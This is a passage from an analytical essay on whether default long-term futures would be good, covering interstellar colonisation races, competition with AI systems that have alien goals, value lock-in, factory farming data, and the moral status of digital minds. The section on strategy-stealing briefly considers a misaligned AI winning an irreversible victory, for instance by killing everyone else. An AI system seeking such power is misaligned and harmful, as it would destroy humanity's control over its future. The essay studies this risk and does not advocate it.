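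If all this is right and the two civilisations split the universe equally, the future is worth about half as much as one the Eudaimonians had to themselves. That is just enough for a mostly-great future, provided the Locusts' half isn't full of suffering.

### How much would a race for the stars waste?

The economist Robin Hanson reached a bleaker conclusion in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He modelled colonists who settle a star, grow there, and then launch "seeds" towards new stars. In the model, nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it belongs to whoever lands first. The colonists want different things, and the process lasts long enough for the fastest to take over the leading edge of the expansion.

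The growth in a colony's numbers from one stop to the next is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources it has gathered, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. If G were 2, some colonists could leave earlier or fly faster, accept the loss of more seeds, and still pull ahead. The others would have to do the same or fall behind. The pressure stops only when G falls to 1. A colony that can afford a million seeds would then travel in such a way that, on average, 999,999 of them failed. Colonists at the leading edge would have spent all their potential growth on speed, with nothing left over for anyone to enjoy.

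Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind this edge, and Hanson's model allows large amounts of unused resources to remain there. Hanson agreed with Shulman that patient colonists could keep much of the resources not used up in the race. But they would have to compete as fiercely as everyone else and stop only when they had fallen too far behind to matter, which he thought would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

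A race can be wasteful even if everyone in it has good values. Suppose that two civilisations each own half of one galaxy and burn part of it to compete for a second. If one burns a and the other burns b, the first ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

galaxies. When each does the best it can given what the other is doing, both burn a quarter of a galaxy and end up with 0.75. By agreeing to split the second galaxy they could have had 1 each. With ten equal competitors, the total waste rises to 90% of a galaxy.

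This example assumes that burning more resources always wins more territory, which may be false near the speed of light. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed more than triples the energy a probe needs and, ignoring the expansion of space, shortens a journey of 10 billion light years by about 90 million years. Going to 99.99% more than triples the energy again but saves only another 9 million years. A small fraction of a civilisation's resources might therefore be enough to launch probes at close to the best useful speed. On the other hand, 9 million years matters a lot if the second to arrive gets nothing. A civilisation could also use extra resources to launch more probes, even if it couldn't make them much faster.

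The amount of waste also depends on how many times colonists have to stop. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Long-range settlement would involve few generations, and competition might produce different strategies. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe could then copy itself and send probes to every star in its galaxy. Selection would have very few generations in which to favour recklessness if colonists settled the universe this way.

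*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) argues that the kind of colonist who wins depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They would have to coordinate before the race began. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, an online exchange with the computer scientist Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson explained that if some colonists slip ahead of an agreed pace, the effort needed to catch them grows roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai answered that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Forethought's plan to put an enforcer on every probe would avoid the chase, but only if nobody launched a probe without one.

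### Competitors who can't be copied or bargained with

Christiano later applied the same reasoning to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with alien goals controls 1%. If the humans form 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then none of the 100 competitors has an advantage. Each can expect about 1% of the influence, so humans would keep about 99%. The argument works only if people can copy, or "steal", whatever strategy the AI uses.

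Human workers wouldn't have to be as good as machines for human values to compete. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, compares the situation to parents who, out of love for their children, hire a guard to protect them. The guard does the work on the parents' behalf, and AI systems might likewise do nearly all the competing on behalf of human values.

Carlsmith points out that wasteful races and failures to copy a rival's strategy need different remedies. A utilitarian and someone who wants to make paperclips both lose when they burn galaxies to beat each other, so both have a reason to agree to slow down. Locusts have no such reason, because they want to burn galaxies. If burning a galaxy brought a decisive lead, the utilitarian could match the Locusts only by destroying what she had hoped to use. Someone would have to prevent Locusts from arising,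 or restrain them before they grew strong.

Other people with good values might also be unable to copy their rivals. They may refuse to lie or steal, have fragile human bodies to protect, or hold views that are harder to spread by persuasion. They also have to spend resources to keep their successors' values from changing, while rivals who don't care what their successors want can use those resources elsewhere.

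Dai had raised a similar objection in the comments on Christiano's original argument. Competition might change people's values before they manage to build AI systems that plan for the long run and preserve those values. Even if people built such systems in time, the systems might be too inefficient to survive against cruder rivals, though Dai allowed that one could survive if it had no competitors. He also noted that many AI researchers seemed to prefer designs made from a jumble of rules of thumb, which wouldn't have stable goals.

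Christiano replied that a competitor who can't reason about the future looks weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, for instance by killing everyone else. He put humanity's chance of handling the problem between 50% and 90%. He also conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, which his argument hadn't addressed. That is a large concession, because a cruder system would have its best chance of winning an irreversible victory during the transition.

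### Futures that nobody chose

Dai feared what Assadi calls an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

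People today have more freedom to do things that don't help them compete, but Assadi warns that this may be temporary. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out uncompetitive customs. If growth and invention eventually stop, population could catch up with resources, and competition would have enough time to weed out those customs.

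According to Assadi, any of three conditions could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but make the world worse. Separate powers could agree to avoid them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them. Shulman's Eudaimonians rely on the third condition once they stop expanding.

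If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have failed. Assadi doesn't choose any numbers, but the formula shows how confident an optimist has to be. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones fail, the risk is at least 12.5%. To bring this minimum down to 1%, each condition would need about a 78% chance.

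An evolutionary future could still be good. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) that human values came from the same struggle for scarce resources that produced all complex life. Competition has therefore created love and friendship at least once. But it did so among creatures of similar strength who needed each other's help, whereas owners could copy and edit digital workers at will. Assadi cites Nick Bostrom's suggestion that these workers might even lose consciousness if it didn't help them work. Human evolution therefore shows that competition needn't destroy what people value, but we can't infer from it that more competition would preserve those things.

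### What if the lasting decisions come early?

Selection may not have enough time to give people who care about the long run most of the influence. Assadi explains how advanced AI could preserve a set of values indefinitely. AI systems needn't age or die, they can correct errors in their stored goals, and their owners may be able to reset them if those goals drift. A government or company that put such systems in charge of enforcing its laws could lock in a society's values soon after building the systems.

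Christiano's argument works only if patient people have time to outgrow everyone else before anyone fixes the goals, whereas Shulman's requires goals to stay fixed from the moment the probes leave. If lasting decisions came ten years after advanced AI, altruists who spread 10% faster each year would have grown from 1% to only about 2.7% of the population. The patient family from the earlier example would be only about a third richer than the other family. Early decisions would mostly preserve the values of whoever was powerful at the time, whether or not they had thought about the distant future.

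Altruists could try to make their own values permanent before fanatics overtook them. In Crawford's example, altruists outnumber fanatics only until each group makes up about 11% of the population, so they would need the support of many impatient people. They might also be reluctant to lock in values they weren't yet sure about.

If altruists could buy distant galaxies cheaply from people who care only about the next fifty years, they wouldn't have to wait centuries for their fortunes to grow. But they would have to buy them before anyone made the lasting decisions, and patient egoists and zealots could buy galaxies too.

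## Do factory farming and digital minds refute the case?

Chickens can't save, trade or compete for influence as altruists can, so how well they live depends on the people who own them and the people who buy their meat. Most farm animals probably live worse now than they did a century ago, because in that time people in rich and mostly democratic countries developed factory farming, and much of the world copied it. This suggests that wealth, knowledge and liberal values don't reliably make people kinder to those at their mercy.

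### How large is the harm?

The term "factory farm" has no single definition. American regulators count farms that confine large numbers of animals for at least 45 days a year, and they class a chicken farm with 37,500 birds as only medium-sized. According to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023), about 99% of American livestock live on such farms. Worldwide, the share is about 74% of farmed land animals, or 23 billion at any one time, and 94% of all farmed animals including fish.

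The global estimates come from the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, and are rough. The institute puts the number of fish on farms at any time at between 39 billion and 216 billion, and warns that its figure for land animals relies heavily on a source with unclear methods.

Slaughter figures are more reliable. Using United Nations data, Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) gives a total of 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024. That was 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. The count excludes fish, which governments record by weight, and the male chicks that the egg industry kills soon after they hatch.

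Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering in animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. This depends on how much an animal's misery counts. Suppose the average animal on a factory farm is as badly off, by the standards of its species, as the average person is well off. If each of the 23 billion land animals counts a tenth as much as a person, their misery cancels about 28% of the happiness of 8.2 billion people. If each counts 36% as much, it cancels all of it. Adding 111 billion fish, the Sentience Institute's central estimate, lowers that 36% to about 6%.

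### Do people eat less meat as they get richer?

So far, most people have eaten more meat as they became richer. Our World in Data's *People in richer countries tend to eat more meat* describes a strong relationship between a country's income per head and its meat supply. China's meat supply rose from 4 kilograms per person in 1962, when most people there were extremely poor, to 70 kilograms in 2022, according to Our World in Data. Heath (2026) reports in *People eat six times as much chicken than 65 years ago* that the world average rose from 25 to 47 kilograms between 1961 and 2022. World meat production rose from about 71 million to 361 million tonnes over the same years, according to Farming News.

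This growth is slowing. In *Meat*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects people to eat 412 million tonnes of meat a year by 2035, 12% more than in the mid-2020s. It expects consumption per head to grow less than half as fast as in the previous decade. In rich countries, it expects ageing populations, high prices and concerns about health, the environment and animal welfare to limit demand. Clare Whitton, Diana Bogueva and colleagues studied 35 countries in 2021 and found that meat consumption per head stops rising once income reaches about $40,000 per head. Only six of the countries had reached that point.

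An optimist can therefore argue that meat consumption rises as people escape poverty and falls once they are rich enough to care about how animals live. But if people switch from beef to chicken, the number of animals can keep rising even after the tonnage levels off, because it takes well over a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one cow. The OECD forecast includes an extra 29 million tonnes of poultry a year by 2035. If a bird yields about 2 kilograms of meat, that is roughly 15 billion more birds a year.

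### What people say and what they buy

Many people who buy factory-farmed meat disapprove of how farmers produce it. Sentient Media reports that Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates, surveyed 1,049 American adults about standard practices. Some 85% called battery cages for hens unacceptable, 84% said the same about the narrow crates that hold pregnant pigs, and 82% about crowded barns for chickens. In March 2026 the animal charity ASPCA surveyed 1,000 Americans who buy animal products, and 81% wanted welfare labels for chicken to require slower-growing breeds, according to its *Research and Surveys on Food & Farming Systems*.

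Such answers may exaggerate how much people care. In 2017 the Sentience Institute surveyed 1,094 American adults, and 49% supported a ban on factory farming while 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Yet Animal Charity Evaluators pointed out that 97% of them also agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and nobody has the right to tell them what to do. The research group Rethink Priorities tested the result again in *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. Support for banning slaughterhouses was about 8% among people asked to explain their reasoning, according to Faunalytics' *Looking Closer At U.S. Attitudes Toward Factory Farming*, compared with 20% among those who didn't have to explain. In a larger survey of 2,698 people, it was 16%.

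Real votes show a similar pattern. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals in very tight confinement. But 63% of Swiss voters rejected an end to factory farming in 2022. In 2024 Denver's voters refused to close the city's slaughterhouse, and 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, turned down a ban on large animal farms. In a study of hypothetical elections, *How U.S. Voters Respond To Candidates Making Farmed Animal Policy Proposals*, candidates who wanted stricter welfare rules could expect 61% of the vote, compared with about 40% for those who wanted to lift limits on farm size.

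Many voters seem willing to make everyone pay a little more for eggs even if they buy the cheapest eggs themselves. This is what you would expect if animal welfare is a moral public good. It is encouraging for optimists, but most people's concern seems to stop well short of objecting to the farms' existence. Learning the arguments helps a little, since students in Schwitzgebel's experiments bought somewhat less meat after a class on meat ethics.

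### Would abundance and substitutes end it?

The optimist's best reply is that hardly anyone wants animals to suffer. People want cheap meat, and the suffering is a by-product of producing it. A civilisation thousands of times richer than ours could easily afford to give every hen a meadow, or to make identical eggs without hens.

Something similar happened to working horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, because farmers bought tractors, not because they changed their minds about horses. But new technology can remove one reason to harm animals while making it easier to harm them for others. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps during the nineteenth century. Whalers then got faster ships and explosive harpoons, and manufacturers found new uses for the oil in soap and margarine. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in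 the twentieth century, more than in any earlier century.

Removing cages from egg farms adds only a few cents to the cost of an egg, so it is a good test of whether people will pay to prevent cruelty when doing so is cheap. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from under 10% in 2015 to about 40% at the end of 2024. By then, several states had banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, and hundreds of companies had promised to stop buying them. Campaigners who track such promises worldwide report that companies have kept about nine in ten of those that have come due.

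But support weakened when prices rose. When bird flu made eggs scarce early in 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free law for several months. That July, the US Justice Department sued California, claiming that the state's rules made eggs more expensive. The European Commission promised in 2021 that it would propose phasing out cages by 2023, but it missed the deadline for the proposal. More costly reforms have done worse. In 2024 KFC dropped a pledge to stop using fast-growing chickens in Britain by 2026, although most people tell pollsters they disapprove of such breeds.

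Meat substitutes have done badly so far. According to the Good Food Institute, which promotes them, sales of plant-based meat in American shops fell from about $1.4 billion in 2021 to $1.2 billion in 2024. Revenue at Beyond Meat, the best-known producer, fell from $465 million to $326 million over the same period. Price matters to some customers, since the supermarket chain Lidl reported that sales of its plant-based range in Germany rose by more than 30% when it cut prices to match those of meat and dairy.

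Price may not matter enough for cheap substitutes to displace farmed meat. In a 2020 study, Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk asked Americans to choose between burgers at various prices. Their results implied that at equal prices 72% of buyers would choose ordinary beef, 23% one of two plant-based products, and 5% beef grown from cells. They estimated that beef would keep most of the market even if the alternatives cost half as much. The choices were hypothetical, and few participants are likely to have tasted cell-grown beef.

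Cell-grown or "cultivated" meat ought to be the real solution, since it could be identical to meat from an animal. The first cultivated burger cost about $330,000 to make in 2013. In 2024 the company Good Meat began selling frozen chicken strips in Singapore for the equivalent of about $45 a kilogram, but only 3% of each strip was cultivated chicken, and most of the rest was plant protein.

*How U.S. Voters Respond To Candidates Making Farmed Animal Policy Proposals* reports bans on the sale of cultivated meat in seven American states. Italy banned it in 2023. The Texas and Indiana bans last only two years, and none of the bans stops research elsewhere. But they show that a society may block a substitute for farmed meat to protect farmers or a way of life, even if nobody involved wants animals to suffer.

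Advanced AI could speed up work on cultivated meat, but AI is also helping livestock farmers. The OECD describes AI systems that detect disease and adjust feeding, and robots that cut up carcasses. These could make ordinary meat cheaper. The optimist is probably still right that farm animals would stop suffering on this scale in a very advanced economy. Raising a whole bird for its breast meat is inefficient, and people who had never needed to eat animals might find the practice revolting. But substitutes would help only if people adopted them before making lasting decisions about how to treat other beings, and they wouldn't protect beings for whom there was no substitute.

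### Why digital minds could be easier to neglect

The next beings to suffer as a by-product could be digital minds. If some AI systems are conscious, people may treat them like other software, which owners can copy, alter and delete. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this could be wrong in several ways even if the minds never suffered. Their lives might be much worse than they could have been. Shutting them down might be a kind of killing, and owning them might be wrong in itself.

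Copying makes mistakes worse. A farmer has to hatch and feed every chicken, while a company that has built one digital worker can run a billion copies of it. If the design happens to include some form of distress, every copy has it too. The company could also edit out any tendency to complain without removing the cause of the distress.

Suffering in digital minds would be hard for outsiders to notice. A lame chicken limps, and people can recognise its pain because its nerves and behaviour are much like their own. A language model learns to talk about feelings from human writing, and its developers then train it to talk about itself in a particular way. Its statements about being miserable or content are therefore weak evidence of what it feels, if anything.

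In other respects, digital minds have better prospects than chickens. Hens suffer in cages because evolution gave them urges to walk, perch and build nests. Engineers don't have to give a digital worker any needs that its work would frustrate. They might make it enjoy its work or leave out consciousness altogether, and neither has to cost much. No equally cheap fix exists for a battery hen. The danger is greatest if suffering turns out to be useful, for instance because minds that feel something like pain learn faster.

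### What if people give rights to machines that feel nothing?

People could also make the opposite mistake and grant rights to systems that have no experiences or interests. A chatbot that says it is afraid of death may win more sympathy than a silent program that really suffers. Society might then spend vast resources on systems that cannot be benefited or harmed, and neglect beings that matter morally.

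Giving digital beings votes would be even riskier than giving them resources. Suppose a country with 8 billion human voters gave the vote to a million digital citizens, and their number doubled every year. After 13 years they would outnumber the human voters. Anyone who could afford the computers could win an election by copying their digital supporters. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that digital beings might come to control most of society in this way, which would be a near-total loss on moral views that give special importance to human values.

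Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed both dangers in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They noted that some digital minds might get far more happiness than a human from the same resources. Ignoring those minds could be a moral catastrophe, but giving them everything they had a claim to might leave humans with nothing. A cautious society could protect digital minds from cruelty, as most countries do with animals, long before it gave them votes. Little would be lost by protecting them if they turned out to feel nothing.

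### What people think, and what they have done so far

Many people take the possibility of sentient AI seriously. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute found in 2023 that one in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% wanted to ban its development.

AI researchers are less inclined than the public to think that AI is already conscious, but they expect that it probably will be by 2100. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public in 2024. The median researcher put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed that year at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's median estimates for the same dates were 5%, 30% and 60%.

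A few companies have acted on this uncertainty. Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025. That August it let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and in November it promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, so that it could bring retired models back. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that companies should instead avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would start to campaign for its rights.

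Some lawmakers have already ruled out such rights. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's courts and agencies to grant legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals, plants and bodies of water. Idaho and North Dakota passed similar laws in 2022 and 2023. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare all AI systems non-sentient and forbid anyone to marry one. Legislatures can change such laws if the evidence changes, but by declaring that no AI is sentient, they would decide a scientific question by vote before anyone knows what future systems will be like.

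This is still a better start than farm animals had. Researchers, companies and a large part of the public are discussing the welfare of digital minds before anyone has shown that they exist. But the measures taken so far have cost almost nothing. This concern will be tested when treating a model well would mean giving up a profitable product, as treating chickens well would have meant for KFC.

### Could a committed minority put things right cheaply?

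The optimistic case doesn't require most people to care about suffering. In 2012 Shulman suggested that a passionate minority in a rich civilisation could make up for a great deal of it, which he compared to buying carbon offsets. People who ran entertainments or simulations containing unhappy minds would not be trying to maximise pain, but people who wanted to create happiness would design minds to be as happy as possible, so a little of their work could outweigh a lot of careless harm.

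Suppose that 1% of all resources go to activities that cause suffering as a by-product, and that a unit of resources used to create happiness produces 10 times as much happiness as a unit used in those activities produces suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, altruists need only 0.1% of all resources to cancel the harm. If suffering counts 100 times as much, they need 10%. If it counts 1,000 times as much, they need 100%.

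On some moral views, no amount would be enough. A person in agony gets nothing from the joy of a stranger on another planet, so someone who thinks each victim has a right not to be tortured will consider the offset irrelevant. Some people also hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering, so to them Shulman's offsets would leave the future as bad as before.

The minority could do better by preventing the harm. Shulman suggested that a simulated character who appears to be in pain could be played by a program that enjoys acting. Most customers want a convincing story and wouldn't care whether the characters really felt pain. Altruists could remove the suffering by paying for the acting programs, which should satisfy people with nearly any moral view. This wouldn't work for a sadist who wanted the pain to be real, or perhaps for scientists who needed an exact simulation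 of a conscious brain. It would also require some way to inspect what people run on their own computers.

Either plan depends on somebody wanting to pay for it, because farm animals and digital minds without rights can't bargain for themselves. If nobody with power cared about them, even a cheap remedy would go unused.

Experience with farm animals gives some support to both sides. Only about one American in twenty is vegetarian or vegan, yet campaigners with modest budgets have helped to get more than 100 million hens out of cages. But American farms still raise over nine billion meat chickens a year, most of them from fast-growing breeds. Meat eaters can also offset their diets by donating to animal charities. The fundraising organisation FarmKind estimates that this costs about $23 a month for an average American diet, but very few people pay it. People in a far richer society might, but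 the price would have to fall a long way relative to their incomes before indifference stopped being an obstacle.

### The pessimists' case

Brian Tomasik, a writer who gives priority to reducing suffering, thinks there would probably be more of it if humans or their descendants settled space. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he puts the chance at about 70%, even if human values stay in control. People might spread wildlife to other planets, and most wild animals die in pain soon after birth. Scientists might simulate the evolution of life on millions of worlds, and generals might simulate wars in enough detail for the simulated soldiers to suffer. AI systems might contain vast numbers of small learning programs with something like pain, which Tomasik calls suffering subroutines.

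Humanity could also reduce suffering by rescuing wild animals on other planets, but Tomasik expects this to matter less. Nobody has found any such animals, and environmentalists might object to interfering with them. His main argument is that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's light, and a civilisation that captured most of it could run many orders of magnitude more minds. Total suffering would then increase unless it was extremely rare among those minds.

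Tomasik's estimate counts suffering but not happiness. If the number of minds grew a millionfold and the proportion who suffered fell to a thousandth of today's level, there would be a thousand times as much suffering, even though nearly everyone might be doing very well. Someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering could accept the 70% figure and still expect a wonderful future.

Tomasik also rejects the hope that later generations could stop expanding if they discovered that expansion was harmful. He thinks most people who found a new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. He nevertheless opposes trying to block space settlement, because the few people who fear suffering would probably fail and can achieve more by accepting settlement in return for safeguards. His estimate deliberately leaves out such compromises, which could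 prevent much of the harm he predicts if they worked.

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Anthis argues, with less emphasis on suffering alone, that the expected value of humanity's expansion is not highly positive. He worries that the beings who can be harmed may not be the ones making decisions. A civilisation could build powerful systems that feel nothing and helpless ones that feel a great deal, and the helpless ones couldn't fight for better treatment as women and workers did. Anthis treats the growth of factory farming as evidence that humanity's power to do harm can grow faster than its concern for those it harms.

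These arguments show how a future could go wrong more convincingly than they show how likely that is. Tomasik doesn't derive the 70% figure in detail, and nobody knows which computations are conscious. But an optimist can't dismiss the arguments as far-fetched, because factory farming has already combined cheap production, powerless victims and consumers who mostly ignore the suffering.

### Which claims do these examples damage?

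Factory farming refutes the general rule that societies with more wealth, knowledge and liberal values always treat the powerless better, but one counterexample can't refute a claim about what most futures would be like. Factory farming most weakens the claim that default futures would be very good in absolute terms, because that claim usually relies on imagining how humans would live. Humans could be happy, free and peaceful while other beings suffered so much that the world was not good overall. If farm animals have enough moral weight, the present world may already be like this.

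How much damage digital minds do depends on the way in which people neglect them. Imagine that they make up 99% of a future population, and give the best possible life a value of 1. If every human has such a life and every digital mind has a pleasant but limited one worth 0.1, the average is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109.

In this scenario, everyone's life is worth living and the world might reasonably be called very good, but it has only about 11% of the value it could have had. This kind of neglect refutes only the claim that default futures are near-best.

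If each digital life is instead slightly bad, with a value of −0.01, the average is

0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

The humans are as happy as before, but the world is barely better than an empty one. If those lives are any worse, the future is worse than no future at all, and even the weakest claim fails. If no amount of happiness can compensate for extreme suffering, as some views hold, that claim could fail with far fewer victims.

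Giving power to machines that feel nothing would do a different kind of damage, because whatever they controlled would produce little or no value. That could rule out a near-best future, but people might still live very well on what was left if the machines let them keep it.

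## Do narrow-target views rest on an idiosyncratic standard?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people are free and happy and hardly any animal or digital being suffers, probably falls far short of what humanity could achieve. Almost anyone can see what is wrong with a future full of miserable chickens or digital workers, but it is much harder to see what is wrong with this one. An optimist can reply that little is wrong with it and that Moorhouse and MacAskill are judging it by a flawed standard.

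On this account, common-sense utopia looks like a failure only to someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the resources used, across billions of galaxies, or who judges every future against the best conceivable use of matter. Most people do neither. Nobody thinks a happy family has lost nearly all its value because the parents could have had more children, and it seems just as odd to say this of a happy civilisation because it stayed in one solar system.

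The implications for gambles seem odder still. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems, so on a strictly linear view, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a 2025 summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble with a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their own intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, but they conclude that these intuitions are mistaken. Philosophers usually test moral theories against judgments like this one, however, so a critic may prefer to reject the theory instead.

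Some critics think scale doesn't matter at all. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in reply to comments about an earlier book by MacAskill: "I genuinely don’t care how big the population is." He thinks you can't harm potential people by not creating them. On that view, common-sense utopia is no worse for being small.

### How much do ordinary people care about scale?

Surveys support part of the charge. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018), Matthew Hornsey, Paul Bain and colleagues asked thousands of people in many countries how much they would ideally have of various good things. In Hornsey's summary, people wanted about 75% of a good thing. Even if a pill could keep people young forever, the median ideal lifespan was only about 120 years. Someone with such modest wishes would probably find life in common-sense utopia close to ideal. But the questions were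 about people's own lives, and someone who wants 120 good years for themselves may still think that more people should have them.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) tested this in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People thought it was good to create a happy person, and they preferred the larger of two populations that were equally happy on average. Alexander's indifference to size therefore isn't the typical view. The linear view isn't typical either, because people also cared about average happiness and balanced it against the total when the two conflicted. They gave more weight to the total when asked to reflect, which supports Moorhouse and MacAskill a little, though participants reflected for only a few minutes.

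People also value a good future very highly when someone describes it to them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the British public to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only 23% thought the gap between the second and third was larger than the gap between the first and second. The share rose to 77% when the researchers told participants that survivors would go on to have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. That future resembles common-sense utopia, and most participants thought losing it was worse than losing billions of lives.

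None of these studies offered people a choice between a guaranteed utopia and a gamble on something better. Most would probably take the guarantee, but intuitions about very large numbers are poor evidence. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Few people would say on reflection that another 198,000 birds are worth only $8. If people can't feel the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds, their feeling no difference between one solar system and a billion galaxies is weak evidence that the two are equally valuable.

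### Would ordinary worldviews approve of common-sense utopia?

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that you needn't be a utilitarian to think a seemingly successful society has lost much of its value. Supporters of many ordinary worldviews see the present world as a moral catastrophe. In the table below, the first two columns follow Moorhouse and MacAskill's list, and the third covers whether common-sense utopia would solve the problem.

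| Worldview | What its supporters may see as a catastrophe today | Would common-sense utopia solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most religious views | Most people follow the wrong faith or none | Only if people freely converted |
| Conservative morality | Sex before marriage, falling marriage and birth rates, gambling and drug use | Probably not |
| Opposition to abortion | More than 70 million abortions a year | Perhaps, if technology ended unwanted pregnancy |
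| Cosmopolitanism | Millions of children die of preventable diseases, and borders keep people poor | Mostly |
| Environmentalism | Climate change and the loss of species and ecosystems | Mostly on Earth, though settling space might be a new wrong |
| Socialism | Capitalism, extreme inequality and alienated workers | It depends on who owns what |

The list shows that people commonly think a single flaw can spoil a great deal. It also shows why material success won't satisfy everyone, since a liberal would think less of a society that enforced conservative sexual morality. But about half of these complaints would mostly disappear in common-sense utopia, so the worldviews behind them give little reason to consider it a failure.

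People can also call something a catastrophe without scoring a future that contains it below 0.5. Imagine two futures that differ only in that one has 70 million abortions a year and the other has none. To score the first at less than half the second, an opponent of abortion would have to prefer a coin toss between the second future and extinction to the certainty of the first. Very few would, though a believer who thought most of humanity was heading for eternal punishment might make the equivalent choice, because far more would be at stake. So the reply shows that people other than utilitarians can find fault with a rich, free society, but it doesn't show that most people would call such a society less than mostly great.

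### Why linear views are so hard to satisfy

For a future to score well on a linear view, almost all reachable resources have to serve some good purpose, and that purpose has to be very nearly the best one. Even a civilisation that had settled every galaxy could fail the second condition. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the value of different uses to have a fat tail, with a few uses far better than nearly all the others. If the best use of a star produced 100 times as much value as using it to support ordinary happy people, a universe full of such people would score 0.01.

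Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence comes partly from reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man meant it literally. They also cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such ratios are hard to interpret because there is no standard unit of intensity.

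A better argument only requires you to suspect that some possible experiences are far better than ordinary joy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best possible experiences are 1,000 times as good as ordinary joy, and a 90% chance that they are no better. Their expected value is then about 101 times that of ordinary joy. To avoid this conclusion, you would have to be very confident that minds unlike ours couldn't have much better lives than we do.

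### Why most limits on value don't help

The obvious way to avoid strange gambles is to put an upper limit on value, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with such a limit are still fussy.

If the limit applies to the whole universe, it makes almost no difference to humanity's choices. The universe is probably large enough to contain many other civilisations. Suppose they have already created a million times as much good as humanity ever could. Each extra bit of good adds less value than the one before, but humanity's whole contribution is so small by comparison that its last bit adds almost as much as its first. Achieving half of humanity's potential therefore adds almost exactly half as much value as achieving all of it, as it would on a linear view.

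The limit has to apply instead to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. It also has to be low enough that a single solar system could provide much of the value it allows. Even then, a lot depends on how the view combines good and bad.

Some views apply one limit to the total good and another to the total bad, and then add the results. If one star system of happy people gets humanity halfway to the upper limit, and the view treats good and bad symmetrically, one star system of misery gets it halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that filled 10²² star systems with joy and a single one with misery would score at most

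1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

This is a good objection, because the assumption that makes a small utopia enough for a mostly-great future also implies that a small hell would ruin it. A mostly-great future would be even harder to reach by the standards of people who care more about preventing misery than creating joy.

Views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit avoid this problem, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that these views are probably easygoing.

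### Are the objections to the easygoing exception decisive?

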